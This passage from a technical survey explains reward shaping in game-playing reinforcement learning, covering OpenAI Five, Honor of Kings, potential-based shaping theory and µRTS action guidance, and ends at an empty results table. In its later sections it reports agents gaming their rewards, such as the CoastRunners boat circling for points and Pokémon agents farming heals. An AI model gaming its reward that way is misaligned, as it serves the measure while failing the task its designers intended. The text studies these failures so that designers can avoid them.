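Here ρᵢ is what hero i earned from the list of events. After the subtraction, the rewards of all ten heroes add up to zero. OpenAI did this to keep the agents from finding positive-sum situations, in which both teams profit at once. The risk is greater in self-play because both teams usually run the same policy, so if they earned more by leaving each other alone, training would make a truce more likely on both sides. If every hero earns 3 by gathering gold without fighting, every hero receives 0 after the subtraction. A team's total reward is positive only if it earns more than the other team.

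The subtraction also rewards defence without adding entries to the list. When a team destroys a tier-1 tower, each of its heroes earns 2.25 and each defender loses 2.25, so saving the tower is worth as much to the defenders as destroying it is to the attackers. Ye and colleagues made their rewards zero-sum in the same way.

But a zero-sum reward can still favour stalling. A team that gathers gold faster than its opponents gains more reward from a longer match, and a team strong enough to win immediately is often in that position. In the break-even rule, c becomes the difference between the two teams' incomes, which is smaller than the leading team's income but may not be zero.

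Another correction reduces event rewards as the match goes on. Heroes become so much stronger that one who struggled to kill a single creep at the start can later kill several with one blow. The end of a match therefore produces far more reward than the beginning, and Berner and colleagues explain that training would otherwise concentrate on the late game and neglect the opening. They multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by

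0.6^(T / 10 minutes),

where T is the time since the match began. The factor is 1 at the start, 0.6 after 10 minutes, 0.36 after 20 and 0.13 after 40.

Since the reward for winning doesn't shrink, its value relative to the other rewards grows during the match. Ignoring discounting, a win is worth about 12 last hits at the start and 96 after 40 minutes. Stalling also becomes less attractive, because with the final horizon the income needed to make waiting worthwhile rises from about one unit of gold per second to nearly eight. The agent has a reason to hurry as well, since a tower that falls ten minutes later earns it 40 per cent less, in addition to the usual discount. Berner and colleagues give only the imbalance between early and late rewards as their reason for the scaling, so these may be side effects.

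The remaining correction, which OpenAI called "team spirit", shares rewards among teammates. If hero i earns ρᵢ, it receives

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τ · mean(ρ),

where mean(ρ) is the average over the five heroes on its team and τ is a number between 0 and 1. When τ is 0, each hero keeps what it earns, and when τ is 1, all five receive the same. Suppose one hero earns 1 and its teammates earn nothing. With τ at 0.3, that hero receives 0.76 and each teammate 0.06. With τ at 1, each of the five receives 0.2. The team's total is 1 in both cases.

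A hero that keeps all its own rewards has little reason to leave a last hit to a teammate who needs the gold more. Because the goal is for the team to win, Berner and colleagues ultimately wanted τ to be 1. But sharing makes credit assignment harder, because a hero wandering aimlessly would receive a reward whenever a teammate across the map killed a creep. The researchers therefore started with a low τ so each hero could first learn to fight and gather gold, then raised it during training. In 2018, the commentator Blitz said the system's teamwork felt like that of "five selfless players".

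Team spirit also changes the exchange rate between team and individual rewards. A tier-1 tower earns each hero 2.25 whatever τ is. Ignoring lost health, a hero's own death reduces its reward by 1 when τ is 0 and each hero keeps its own rewards, but by only 0.2 when τ is 1 and rewards are fully shared. The tower therefore offsets 2.25 deaths at τ = 0 and 11.25 at τ = 1, so more sacrifices become worthwhile as τ rises.

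Berner and colleagues tested several values of τ in an ablation that covered only early training. They measured skill on the TrueSkill scale, where a random player scores 0, a simple hand-written program about 105 and the final OpenAI Five more than 250. Agents with τ at 0 learned fastest until they reached about 125. Those with τ at 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook them, and those at 0.5 reached 150 and 175 fastest. The researchers expected a τ of 1 to be best later on, but they didn't run the experiment long enough to find out.

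Berner and colleagues trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch on the final version of the game. After 13 days they began raising τ from 0.3 to 0.8. They planned to raise it to 1, but Rerun was winning more than 98 per cent of its games against OpenAI Five before they did. Full sharing was therefore not necessary to play at that level. This doesn't prove that 0.8 is better than 1, because Rerun also avoided the many changes to the game and code that OpenAI Five went through.

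In other settings, sharing rewards has had mixed results. *Megaverse* (2021) trained teams of two and four agents on eight tasks in simulated 3D worlds, raising τ from 0 to 1 over the first billion steps. Team spirit lowered scores in two tasks, exploring a maze and collecting objects, where agents could do well while ignoring each other. It helped in a task where agents stacked boxes into a tower and earned more for boxes placed higher. Without it, teams of four did worse than a single agent because the members competed for the rewards. In the remaining tasks, it made no difference or did harm. Sharing seems to be worth the harder credit assignment mainly when agents would otherwise interfere with each other.

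### Separate value estimates in Honor of Kings

*Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes Tencent's agent for the five-against-five version of Honor of Kings. The researchers made its mixed rewards easier to learn from by having the value network make five predictions, one for each group of rewards. They chose the groups using expert knowledge of the game and the size of the prediction errors in each group.

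| Group | What it covers | Some of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Farming | Gold, experience, mana, attacking monsters, doing nothing | Gold 0.005; experience 0.001; doing nothing −0.00001 |
| Kills, deaths and assists | Also last hits, revealing invisible enemies and the bonuses for killing certain large monsters | Kill 1; death −1; last hit 0.2 |
| Damage | The hero's own health, damage to enemy heroes | Health 3; damage to heroes 0.3 |
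| Pushing | Attacks on turrets and the enemy base | Turrets 1; base 1 |
| Winning | Destroying the enemy base | 2.5 |

The weight for a kill was −0.5 in the earlier list for the one-against-one agent and is 1 here, so the weights differ in sign as well as size. Researchers at the same company chose different exchange rates for different versions of the same game.

During training, each prediction V̂ₖ had its own target, the discounted sum Rₖ of the rewards in its group. The program minimised the sum of the squared errors,

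Σₖ (Rₖ − V̂ₖ)²,

and combined the predictions into an overall value, V̂ = Σₖ wₖV̂ₖ, where wₖ is the weight of group k. If every wₖ is 1, this overall value estimates the same quantity as an ordinary value function, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. Splitting the estimate then leaves the exchange rates and the best policy unchanged.

Separate targets help the network learn because gold arrives steadily, whereas turrets fall rarely and the base only once. If the network predicts only the total and is too high by 1, the error doesn't show whether it overestimated gold or predicted the fall of a turret that stayed standing. With separate targets, it receives a correction for each group. The researchers took the idea from an earlier agent for Ms. Pac-Man. They also gave the value network, which the agent needs only during training, information about the opponents that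 the policy could not see.

In ablations with equal training time and computing power, both changes improved on OpenAI Five's way of estimating value, raising the agent's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength based on match results. The finished agent won 40 of 42 matches against professional teams and 97.7 per cent of 642,047 matches against top-ranked members of the public. Those results also depended on other methods, including a training schedule that began with fixed teams of heroes, so the ablations are better evidence that grouping helps.

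Grouping doesn't correct badly chosen weights. This agent had a discount factor of 0.998 and earned 2.5 for destroying the base, so the break-even income was 0.005 per step, the reward for one unit of gold. The one-against-one agent gathered 850 to 970 gold a minute in its matches against professionals. It acted every 133 milliseconds, so it gathered roughly two units per action. If heroes in the larger game earned gold at a similar rate and their opponents earned much less, the agent could have collected more reward by delaying a safe win. The high win rate doesn't rule this out, because an agent that delays a safe win usually still wins.

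## When extra rewards leave the best strategy unchanged

Event rewards can make it pay to delay a win, and a designer who wants to rule this out by choosing the weights has to redo the sums for every new list. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of extra reward that never changes the best policy, however large it is. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is usually a rough measure of how promising the state is. Whenever the agent moves from a state s to a state s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

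F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent gains reward for moving to a more promising state and loses reward for moving to a less promising one. Ng and colleagues proved that a policy is optimal with this extra reward exactly when it is optimal without it. They also proved that any other form of extra reward changes the best policy in at least one game.

### A loop with and without a potential

A tiny game has two places, a camp and a bridge. From the camp, the agent can only walk to the bridge. From the bridge, it can walk back to the camp or attack the enemy base, which wins and ends the game. Winning earns a reward of 10, every other move earns 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Starting at the camp, an agent that walks to the bridge and attacks has a return of 0.9 × 10 = 9, while one that walks back and forth forever has a return of 0.

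If the designer adds an event reward of 3 for each arrival at the bridge, attacking at once returns 3 + 9 = 12. Walking back and forth earns 3 on every second step, for a total of 3 / (1 − 0.9²), or about 15.8, so the best policy is now to walk back and forth and never attack. This happens whenever the bonus exceeds 10(1 − γ²)/γ, which is 2.1 in this game but would be only 0.006 at the γ of 0.9997 that OpenAI used in 2018.

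A potential can encourage the agent to reach the bridge without this side effect. Let Φ be 0 at the camp, 3 at the bridge and 0 once the game is over.

| | Original reward | With a bonus of 3 | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camp to bridge | 0 | 3 | 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7 |
| Bridge to camp | 0 | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 3 = −3 |
| Bridge to victory | 10 | 10 | 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 3 = 7 |
| Return from attacking at once | 9 | 12 | 2.7 + 0.9 × 7 = 9 |
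| Return from circling for ever | 0 | 15.8 | 0 |

The agent still receives a reward as soon as it reaches the bridge, but it loses 3 on the next step if it turns back. Discounted by one step, that loss is 2.7, which cancels the reward, so a full lap earns nothing. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known failures of reward shaping, such as a simulated bicycle that rode in circles, to bonuses that were not offset in this way.

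### Why the extra rewards cancel

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof of the safe half of the theorem for games that end. Suppose the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on until the game stops at s_N. The discounted sum of its extra rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so these cancel. The same happens to the potential of every state between the first and the last, which leaves

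γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

If the final potential is zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent can't affect its starting state, so every policy's return from that state changes by the same amount. A policy that was better than another by 2 is still better by 2, so the extra reward preserves the whole ranking of policies. Training rarely gets beyond a nearly optimal policy, but Klassen (2016) notes in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that a nearly optimal policy for the shaped game is also nearly optimal for the original.

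The proof does not depend on the rules of the game or the quality of Φ. A designer could give the highest potential to hopeless positions without changing the best policy, although the agent might take much longer to find it.

### Why no other bonus is safe in every game

A three-state game shows how other bonuses can change the best strategy. The agent can go from the start to the end directly or through a detour. With a potential, the extra rewards along either route add up to −Φ(start). Suppose instead that the designer adds 1 for entering the detour and nothing for any other move. If the original reward was 0.5 for the direct route and 0 for the detour, the totals are now 0.5 and 1, so the detour becomes the better route.

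The general proof works the same way. In *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) take any bonus that isn't potential-based, find two such routes that earn different amounts of it, and build a game whose original reward favours the route with the smaller bonus by half the difference.

Some other bonuses are also harmless in particular games. A bonus of 1 for reaching the bridge would have been harmless, since attacking at once would return 10 and circling about 5.3. Ng and colleagues allow for exceptions when the designer knows more about the game, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) works out the full set of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. But confirming that the bonus of 1 was safe requires knowing what both policies earn.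 Nobody knows what the best policy earns in Dota 2, and a potential is attractive because it doesn't require that knowledge.

### What the guarantee requires

The discount factor in F must be the one that the agent uses in training, as Devlin and Kudenko (2011) specify in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*. It is tempting to leave it out and simply reward the change in potential, but

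Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′).

The bracketed term doesn't change the best strategy. The last term gives the agent a small reward for every step it spends in a state with high potential. With a potential of 3 at the bridge, each lap would earn 0.3, too little to outweigh winning. With a potential of 30, each lap would earn 3, and circling would again return 15.8, compared with 12 for attacking at once.

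Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, used a discount factor of 0.99 to train a simulated robot to run, but found that learning could become unstable when they also discounted the potential. They set the discount factor to 1 in the shaping term alone. Training became faster and more stable, but they acknowledge that they gave up the strict guarantee that shaping leaves the best strategy unchanged.

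The potential must also depend only on the state, so that the agent loses the same amount on leaving a state as it gained on arriving. If it earns 3 for reaching the bridge by one path and 5 by another, but always loses 3 when it leaves, the terms no longer cancel. The state may include information the agent cannot see. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) point out that the terms cancel along every path through the game, whatever information the agent used to choose it. A Dota designer could therefore base a potential on enemy heroes hidden in the fog.

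Early proofs assumed that a state's potential stays fixed throughout training. Devlin and Kudenko removed that restriction in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2012). The potential may change during training, provided that the agent loses on each step the same value it gained on the step before. If the designer raises the bridge's potential from 3 to 5 while the agent is standing there, the agent still loses 3 when it leaves.

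Finally, the potential must be zero in every state where the game ends. Grześ shows why with a game that has two endings, one with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, the other with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. With γ at 0.99, the agent receives about 110 for reaching the first ending and 990 for reaching the second. It prefers the worse ending at any γ above about 0.1. Grześ had earlier suggested giving no extra reward on the last move, but this only shifts the problem to the potentials of the states just before the end.

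Victory must have zero potential, like any other ending, so any preference for it has to come from the original reward. This rule is easy to break in a video game, where giving victory the highest potential seems natural. Training programs also often cut off long matches at a time limit. Grześ counts the state at the cut-off as an ending, so its potential should also be zero. Khabibullaev and Dandekar left the potential unchanged at their limit of 324 steps, where discounting had reduced its contribution to the total discounted reward to at most 4 per cent of the largest potential.

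### Games with several players

In self-play, the best policy depends on what the other players do, so the theorem is stated for Nash equilibria instead of a single best policy. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only its own. Devlin and Kudenko, and independently Lu and colleagues, proved that potential-based rewards leave these equilibria unchanged. The proof fixes the other players' policies and applies the same cancellation to one player at a time. All of that player's returns fall by the same amount, so its best reply doesn't change. Lu and colleagues also show that each player can have its own potential.

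A game can have several equilibria, however, and the extra reward can affect which one the players reach. Devlin and Kudenko tested this on a small game for two agents. The first agent chooses between a safe route, which earns 9, and a risky one. On the risky route, each agent picks an action without consulting the other. They earn 10 if their choices match and lose 10 if they don't. Taking the safe route is an equilibrium, and so is matching on either action. Mismatching is not, because the first agent could switch to the safe route.

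The researchers ran the experiment 100 times, with 100,000 rounds of the game each time. Without shaping, the agents ended up matching 72 per cent of the time. When the state after a match had the highest potential, they always ended up matching, and within 2,000 rounds they were matching more often than the unshaped agents ever did. When the state after a mismatch had the highest potential, they never settled on matching and learned to take the safe route instead, which earned them 9 points a round rather than 10.

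Bad event rewards did much more damage. Another group of agents received plain rewards of 5, 10 and 30 for entering the states that led to a mismatch. They learned to mismatch and lost 10 points in every round. A potential would have had the same effect if the game had ended at the mismatch, before the agents lost the potential again. Grześ proves that a large enough potential at that point would make mismatching a new equilibrium.

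When two players have directly opposed interests, it matters little which equilibrium training reaches, since all of them give the same expected result. It matters more for teammates who learn from separate rewards, because they can settle on a poor way of cooperating that none of them can improve alone. Devlin, Grześ and Kudenko (2011), in *An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice*, tested potentials in KeepAway, a simulated soccer exercise in which one team tries to keep the ball. Potentials that encouraged players to keep their distance from teammates or to take on particular roles changed the team's final performance as well as its speed of learning.

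### A potential is a first guess at the value

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explained what a potential does during training. He studied Q-learning, a method in which the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return it will get if it takes action a in state s. After each move it shifts the estimate by a fraction of the error

r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

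where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state. Compare two such agents. One receives the extra reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The other receives no extra reward, but all its estimates start out higher by Φ(s). For the second agent, the higher estimate at s′ adds γΦ(s′) to the error and the higher estimate at s subtracts Φ(s). Both agents therefore make the same correction after every move, and their estimates stay exactly Φ(s) apart. Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, it doesn't affect which action looks best. Given the same experience, the two agents choose each action with the same probability.

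A potential is therefore equivalent to a first guess at each state's value. As Ng and colleagues suggested, the ideal guess is the state's value under the best policy. In the bridge game, those values are 9 at the camp and 10 at the bridge. Using them as potentials, walking to the bridge earns 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0, attacking earns 10 − 10 = 0, and turning back earns 0.9 × 9 − 10 = −1.9. The best action in every state earns 0 and every mistake earns less, so the agent can identify a mistake from the next reward alone.

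Designers don't have these values for a real game, and wouldn't need to train an agent if they did, but they can approximate them. Klassen describes how Ng and colleagues did this for an agent crossing a grid, where each step gave a reward of −1 and a move went in the intended direction about 80 per cent of the time. They set the potential to minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8. In another version, the agent had to visit several places in order. They estimated the length of the whole task and moved the potential closer to zero by a fifth of that length for each of the five stages completed. A designer could treat the stages of a strategy game in the same way.

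Wiewiora's result covers Q-learning and related methods. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show something similar for PPO, the method used to train OpenAI Five. Once the value function correctly predicts the lower returns, V(s) − Φ(s), an action's advantage is the same with the potential as without it, so the potential can no longer influence the policy. The potential helps while the value function is still wrong, which can be most of training in a long game with a sparse reward.

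### Testing event rewards against the theorem

Typical event rewards look different from potentials, but one can rewrite them in a similar form. Let C be the running total of the event rewards an agent has collected in the current game, so that a reward of 1 for a kill raises C by 1. The event reward on any step is then the change in C. Since C depends only on what has happened so far, it qualifies as a potential if the state includes the history of the game.

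The reward C(after) − C(before) differs from a potential-based reward in two ways. It omits γ, so the agent earns an extra (1 − γ)C on every step. And C doesn't return to zero when the game ends, so the agent keeps everything it has collected, even if it loses. A potential is safe because later deductions cancel the bonuses it gives. Writing a reward as the change in a running total doesn't guarantee this, since designers can write any reward that way, including the disastrous bonus for reaching the bridge.

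OpenAI Five's health reward, which has a weight of 2, comes close to meeting the conditions. Health is part of the state, and a hero that is wounded and then heals ends up roughly where it began. The reward leaves out the discount, but this has little effect. With the final horizon of 840 seconds, the omission adds 2/840, or 0.0024, per second for a hero at full health, which is less than half the reward for a single unit of gold. The potential also isn't zero at the end of the match, but OpenAI reduces event rewards as the match goes on, so after 45 minutes the difference between finishing healthy and finishing dead is only about 0.2.

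That reduction also causes a small error. The rewards shrink by about 5 per cent a minute, so a hero that heals one minute after being hurt recovers only 95 per cent of the reward it lost. To keep the guarantee, OpenAI would have had to scale the potential before taking the difference. The other two corrections, subtracting the enemies' average reward and sharing rewards among teammates, are compatible with the theorem because adding or averaging potential-based rewards produces another potential-based reward.

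Gold is much further from meeting the conditions. A hero never loses the 0.006 reward it gets for each unit of gold, so the potential would be all the gold it has ever earned, which can only rise. Suppose a hero earns 100 gold a minute more than its opponents for 45 minutes. After the reduction over time, that lead adds about 10.6 to its reward before discounting, and it keeps this reward even if its team loses. Winning is worth 10 more than losing once the enemies' rewards are subtracted, so a hero could earn about as much reward from collecting more gold than its opponents as from beating them.

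OpenAI's researchers describe their reward as loosely modelled on potential-based shaping and say that its guarantees "do not apply here". In Dota, gold usually goes with winning, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

A designer could repair the gold reward by subtracting (1 − γ)C on each step and the whole of C at the end. But a hero that earns 500 gold a minute would build up a total of about 53 over 45 minutes, before the enemies' average is subtracted. The final penalty would be ten times the reward for winning, and the agent could learn from the win only if the value function predicted that penalty accurately. Such repairs are easier in short games. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, developed a method for converting exploration bonuses into a potential-based form. In two small grid worlds, the method kept the agent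 from settling on a policy that neglected the task to pursue the bonus, and it could also speed up training.

### What a potential does to training

The theorem concerns the best policy, which a finite training run may never reach. Two potentials with the same guarantee can affect learning very differently. Khabibullaev and Dandekar demonstrated this with PPO agents that had to cross a nine-by-nine grid. A line of wall or lava with a single gap blocked the way, and the agent could see only a small area around itself. Without shaping, it received a reward only at the goal. The researchers tried two potentials, both equal to minus the remaining distance divided by the starting distance. One used the straight-line distance to the goal, and the other used the length of the shortest route through the gap.

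On the lava maps, agents with the shortest-route potential learned faster than agents with no shaping. Agents with the straight-line potential did no better than the unshaped ones, presumably because it often directed them towards the lava. The researchers also tested a plain bonus that rewarded progress towards the goal without penalising moves away from it. No agent learned the task in any of the 20 runs with this bonus. By their calculation, an agent could collect about 2 in discounted reward by stepping back and forth between two neighbouring squares, about the most it could get by going to the goal.

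The straight-line potential also more than doubled lava deaths early in training. Potentials on this map were negative, and the potential is zero when a game ends, so dying raised the agent's potential. Halfway to the goal, stepping into the lava earned an immediate 0.5, while the best step forward earned about 0.12. Over a whole game, the extra rewards add up to the same amount whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so the best policy still avoids the lava. But early in training, the value function can't yet predict the rest of the game, so the agent can rely only on the immediate reward.

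Even with the better potential, based on the shortest route, some runs got stuck in loops and never learned when the researchers narrowed the agent's view on the wall maps. A negative potential gives the agent a small positive reward for standing still, since γΦ(s) − Φ(s) is positive whenever Φ(s) is negative. This looked like a possible cause, so the researchers added 1 to every potential except those at the endings, which turned the reward for standing still into a penalty. The loops persisted, so something else must contribute.

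Adding a constant in this way does not change the best policy, but it can determine whether an agent learns at all. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) tested a Q-learning agent on a 25-by-25 grid, using the true value of each square as the potential. The agent learned quickly when its estimates started at 0, but when they started at 1 or −1 it had not learned the route after 100,000 steps. Starting at 1 is too high, so the estimate for any action falls when the agent tries it, even if the action is right. Starting at −1 is too low, so the estimates for mediocre actions rise when the agent tries them, and it keeps repeating them. Müller and Kudenko derive the constant that corrects for the starting estimates and for any fixed reward per step. They also tested Mountain Car, a standard task in which a car must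 rock back and forth to climb out of a valley and receives a reward of −1 on each step. The constant that offset this penalty produced the best policies.

Müller and Kudenko also point out a flaw that no constant can remove. When the potential is positive, the discount can outweigh a small improvement. If γ is 0.95, a move that raises the potential from 0.50 to 0.52 earns 0.95 × 0.52 − 0.50, or −0.006, so the shaping reward penalises the agent for making progress. Such small improvements are common in long games. They suggest making the potential grow exponentially, so that each improvement is large compared with the potential the agent already has.

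Much recent work aims to spare designers from inventing a potential. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a model that can interpret images to estimate how close a state is to the goal. The model's errors can't change the best policy as long as the potential is zero at the end of every episode. Another option is to use the agent's own value estimates as the potential. Khabibullaev and Dandekar report that Adamczyk and colleagues found in 2025 that this helped in some environments and slowed learning in others. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews twelve families of rewards that change during training and concludes that researchers still don't know how quickly such rewards can change without destabilising the learner.

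For a designer who already has a list of rewards, the main advantage of turning them into potentials may be that their weights need less careful tuning. Jeon and colleagues trained a running robot with three common hand-made rewards, which encouraged it to stay upright, keep its body at a set height and move its legs symmetrically. They trained it once with these rewards added directly at every step and once with the same quantities used as potentials. The potentials sped up training only marginally, but the results depended much less on their weights.

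## How event rewards distort what is learned

Most designers add event rewards directly instead of turning them into potentials, so the best policy for the shaped reward may not be the best way to play. The agent may collect the rewards in ways the designer did not intend, which researchers call reward exploitation or reward hacking. In many recorded cases, the agent found a rewarded event that it could repeat.

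### Events the agent can repeat

In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle to ride to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but "did not punish it for driving away from it" (quoted in Klassen). The bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues reproduced the problem on a 20-by-20 grid in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*. The agent started in the top left corner, had to reach the bottom right, and earned an extra 1 for every move right or down. Over 50 runs of 100 games each, it got worse with practice as it learned that it could collect the bonus without finishing. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a reward of 1 at the goal, going straight there returns about 32, while stepping right and left forever returns about 50. A similar bonus did much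 less harm when the task was to balance a pole on a moving cart, because the aim there was to keep going as long as possible.

A robot soccer player that was rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand next to it and vibrate. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) recounts the case, which Ng and colleagues had described in their paper on potentials.

The most famous example from a commercial game comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players score points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20 per cent more than human players on average, and more than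 is possible by finishing the course normally.

DeepMind (2020) treats the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy. OpenAI took these points from the game's own score rather than designing them, and assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour by AI systems, points out that the boat would probably not have circled if the targets had been laid out differently or the course had had no lagoon. A designer therefore has to check the rewards against the layout of the map as well as the rules of the game.

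Their collection includes a similar case from the strategy game StarCraft II. The agents fought small battles, each controlling one unit, and earned reward for damaging the enemy's health or shields. Units of the Protoss race regrow their shields, so agents could earn reward from the same enemy repeatedly. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the researchers, recalls that agents that could have killed Protoss enemies instead let them recover their shields and then damaged them again.

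Several recent cases come from Pokémon Red, a 1996 role-playing game in which the player travels between towns, catches creatures called Pokémon and uses them in battles. In *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025) trained an agent on roughly the first fifth of the game. It earned 2 for each important battle or step in the story, 0.005 for each new place it stepped on, and a reward for its Pokémon's levels. It also earned 2.5 times the fraction of health a Pokémon regained, so one full recovery was worth more than a step in the story, and the agent lost nothing when a Pokémon was hurt.

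A reward for healing kept some Pokémon-playing agents from advancing through the game. Agents that started with Bulbasaur learned to fight wild Zubats in a cave. Both Pokémon have a move that restores their own health by draining their opponent's, so the battles were nearly endless and Bulbasaur kept earning the agent rewards for healing. Before Bulbasaur fainted, the agent took it to a Pokémon Center, where healing it earned another reward. These agents healed 399 times per game on average, compared with 23 times for skilled human players. None of them reached Cerulean City, on the far side of the cave, but 26 per cent of games with Bulbasaur got there without the healing reward.

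Without the healing reward, however, agents hardly ever visited Pokémon Centers, where players restart after losing, so a defeat sent them back to the beginning. Among agents that started with Squirtle, the standard choice in these experiments, the share of games in which they beat the game's second "gym leader" fell from 27 to 7 per cent, although the runs varied widely. Penalizing lost health, as OpenAI Five's reward function did, might have kept the incentive to heal without making it rewarding to get hurt and heal repeatedly.

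Other designers have penalised repetition. In *PokeRL*, Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026) found that their agent paced between two tiles to collect a small reward for movement. They added penalties for visiting the same tile more than three times, repeating patterns of buttons and staying near one spot. The share of games with loops fell from 41.2 to 4.7 per cent. But they defined a loop in much the same terms as the penalties, so the fall is stronger evidence that the agent learned to avoid the penalties than that it played better.

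An agent can collect even a novelty reward repeatedly in one place. Dharna and colleagues include an account by Peter Whidden, who rewarded a Pokémon agent whenever the screen looked different from those it had already seen. The agent left the first house quickly, then stayed in the starting town, where animated water, flowers and passers-by kept producing new screens. Whidden fixed this by requiring a bigger difference before a screen counted as new.

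### Rewards that come too easily or too soon

An event reward can draw an agent away from better behaviour even if the agent can collect it only once. Pleines and colleagues rewarded each new place once per game. Without that reward, the agent stayed near home and reached none of the milestones. With the standard weight of 0.005, it beat the first gym leader, Brock, in 99 per cent of games, but with ten times that weight it beat him in only 4 per cent. The increase cut the relative value of completing a step in the story from 400 new places to 40, so the agent avoided battles and menus to save time for exploring.

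Skipping battles doesn't seem to have led the agent to explore more. It visited about 3,300 places per game, compared with 4,300 for the standard agent, although the standard agent's runs varied a lot. Game length probably explains part of the difference. Each completed event added 2,048 steps to the game, so an agent that skipped battles had less time to explore.

Dharna and colleagues describe a similar problem in NetHack, a game in which the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and bring it back to the surface. Agents succeed so rarely that researchers usually train them on the game's score, which counts monsters killed, gold collected and levels descended. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels, killing monsters. Going deeper would presumably have offered more points but a greater risk of dying before earning them.

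Timing can distort a choice even when the rewards are equal. In one experiment, Pleines and colleagues let the agent choose its first Pokémon. Squirtle is the best choice against Brock, but the agent always took Charmander, which it could reach one step sooner. Choosing any of the three earned an immediate reward of at least 2. With a discount factor of 0.997, a delay of one step reduces the value of 2 points by 0.006. Beating Brock also earned 2 points, but it took more than 3,000 steps, so at the start it was worth only about 0.0002. Saving one step therefore added about 25 times as much to the return as beating Brock. Small changes to the reward weights would not have helped, because discounting had removed nearly all the value of the later reward.

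### Winning late and not acting at all

Huang and Ontañón recorded a µRTS agent that kept delaying its win against an opponent that acted mostly at random. The agent earned 5 for winning, 1 for each resource it harvested and 1 for each valid attack, among other rewards. In a game they present as typical, it had a busy economy and an army but still had not won by frame 6,000, while an agent rewarded only for the result was about to win at frame 440. With their discount factor of 0.99, delaying the win by one step reduced the value of its reward by 0.05, so harvesting one resource every 20 steps was enough to make up for the delay.

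Penalties can cause the opposite problem and make an agent do too little, as when the Doom agents stopped shooting because using ammunition was heavily penalised. Mudireddy and Patibandla's Pokémon agent pressed the same button repeatedly or did nothing, and large penalties for this made its returns so negative that training collapsed. Penalties about a tenth as large, between 0.02 and 0.2, discouraged the same behaviour without outweighing the rewards.

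The size of the penalty matters a lot early in training, when most attacks fail. Suppose a beginner's attacks succeed one time in ten, with a reward of 1 for success and a penalty of 0.2 for failure. Each attack then loses 0.08 on average, so training makes attacks rarer and the agent never gets enough practice to improve. With a penalty of 0.02, the same beginner gains about 0.08 per attack and keeps trying. An expert who succeeds half the time would gain reward by attacking under either penalty, so attacking remains the best policy, but the larger penalty can stop the agent from learning it.

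### Learning from the result with a shaped agent's help

Huang and Ontañón tried to keep the fast learning that shaped rewards allow while avoiding their distortions. Their method, action guidance, trains two agents on the same games. An auxiliary agent learns from the shaped reward, and a main agent learns only from the sparse one. At first, the auxiliary agent chooses 95 per cent of the actions, which leads the main agent to rewards it might never have found alone. Training corrects for the difference between the two agents' probabilities of choosing those actions. The auxiliary agent's share then falls, in most versions to zero.

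They tested the method on three µRTS tasks.

| Task | Sparse reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the enemy and attack | 1 per valid attack | The same, plus the reduction in distance to the enemy base |
| Produce combat units | 1 per unit | 7 per unit; 1 for each building, resource harvested and resource returned to base |
| Defeat a mostly random opponent | +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss | 5 for a win; 7 per combat unit; 1 for each worker, valid attack, resource harvested and resource returned; 0.2 per building; 0.2 times the reduction in distance |

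Each version had ten training runs with different random seeds. In the "long" version, the auxiliary agent's share stayed at 95 per cent for 2 million steps, then fell to zero over the next 7 million. In the "short" version, these periods were 800,000 and 1 million steps. In the "mixed" version, its share fell to half and stayed there. Each version was also tried with a rule that skipped updates whenever a batch of games contained no reward for the agent. The table gives the average sparse reward and the spread across seeds.

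| Training method | Attack | Combat units | Random opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
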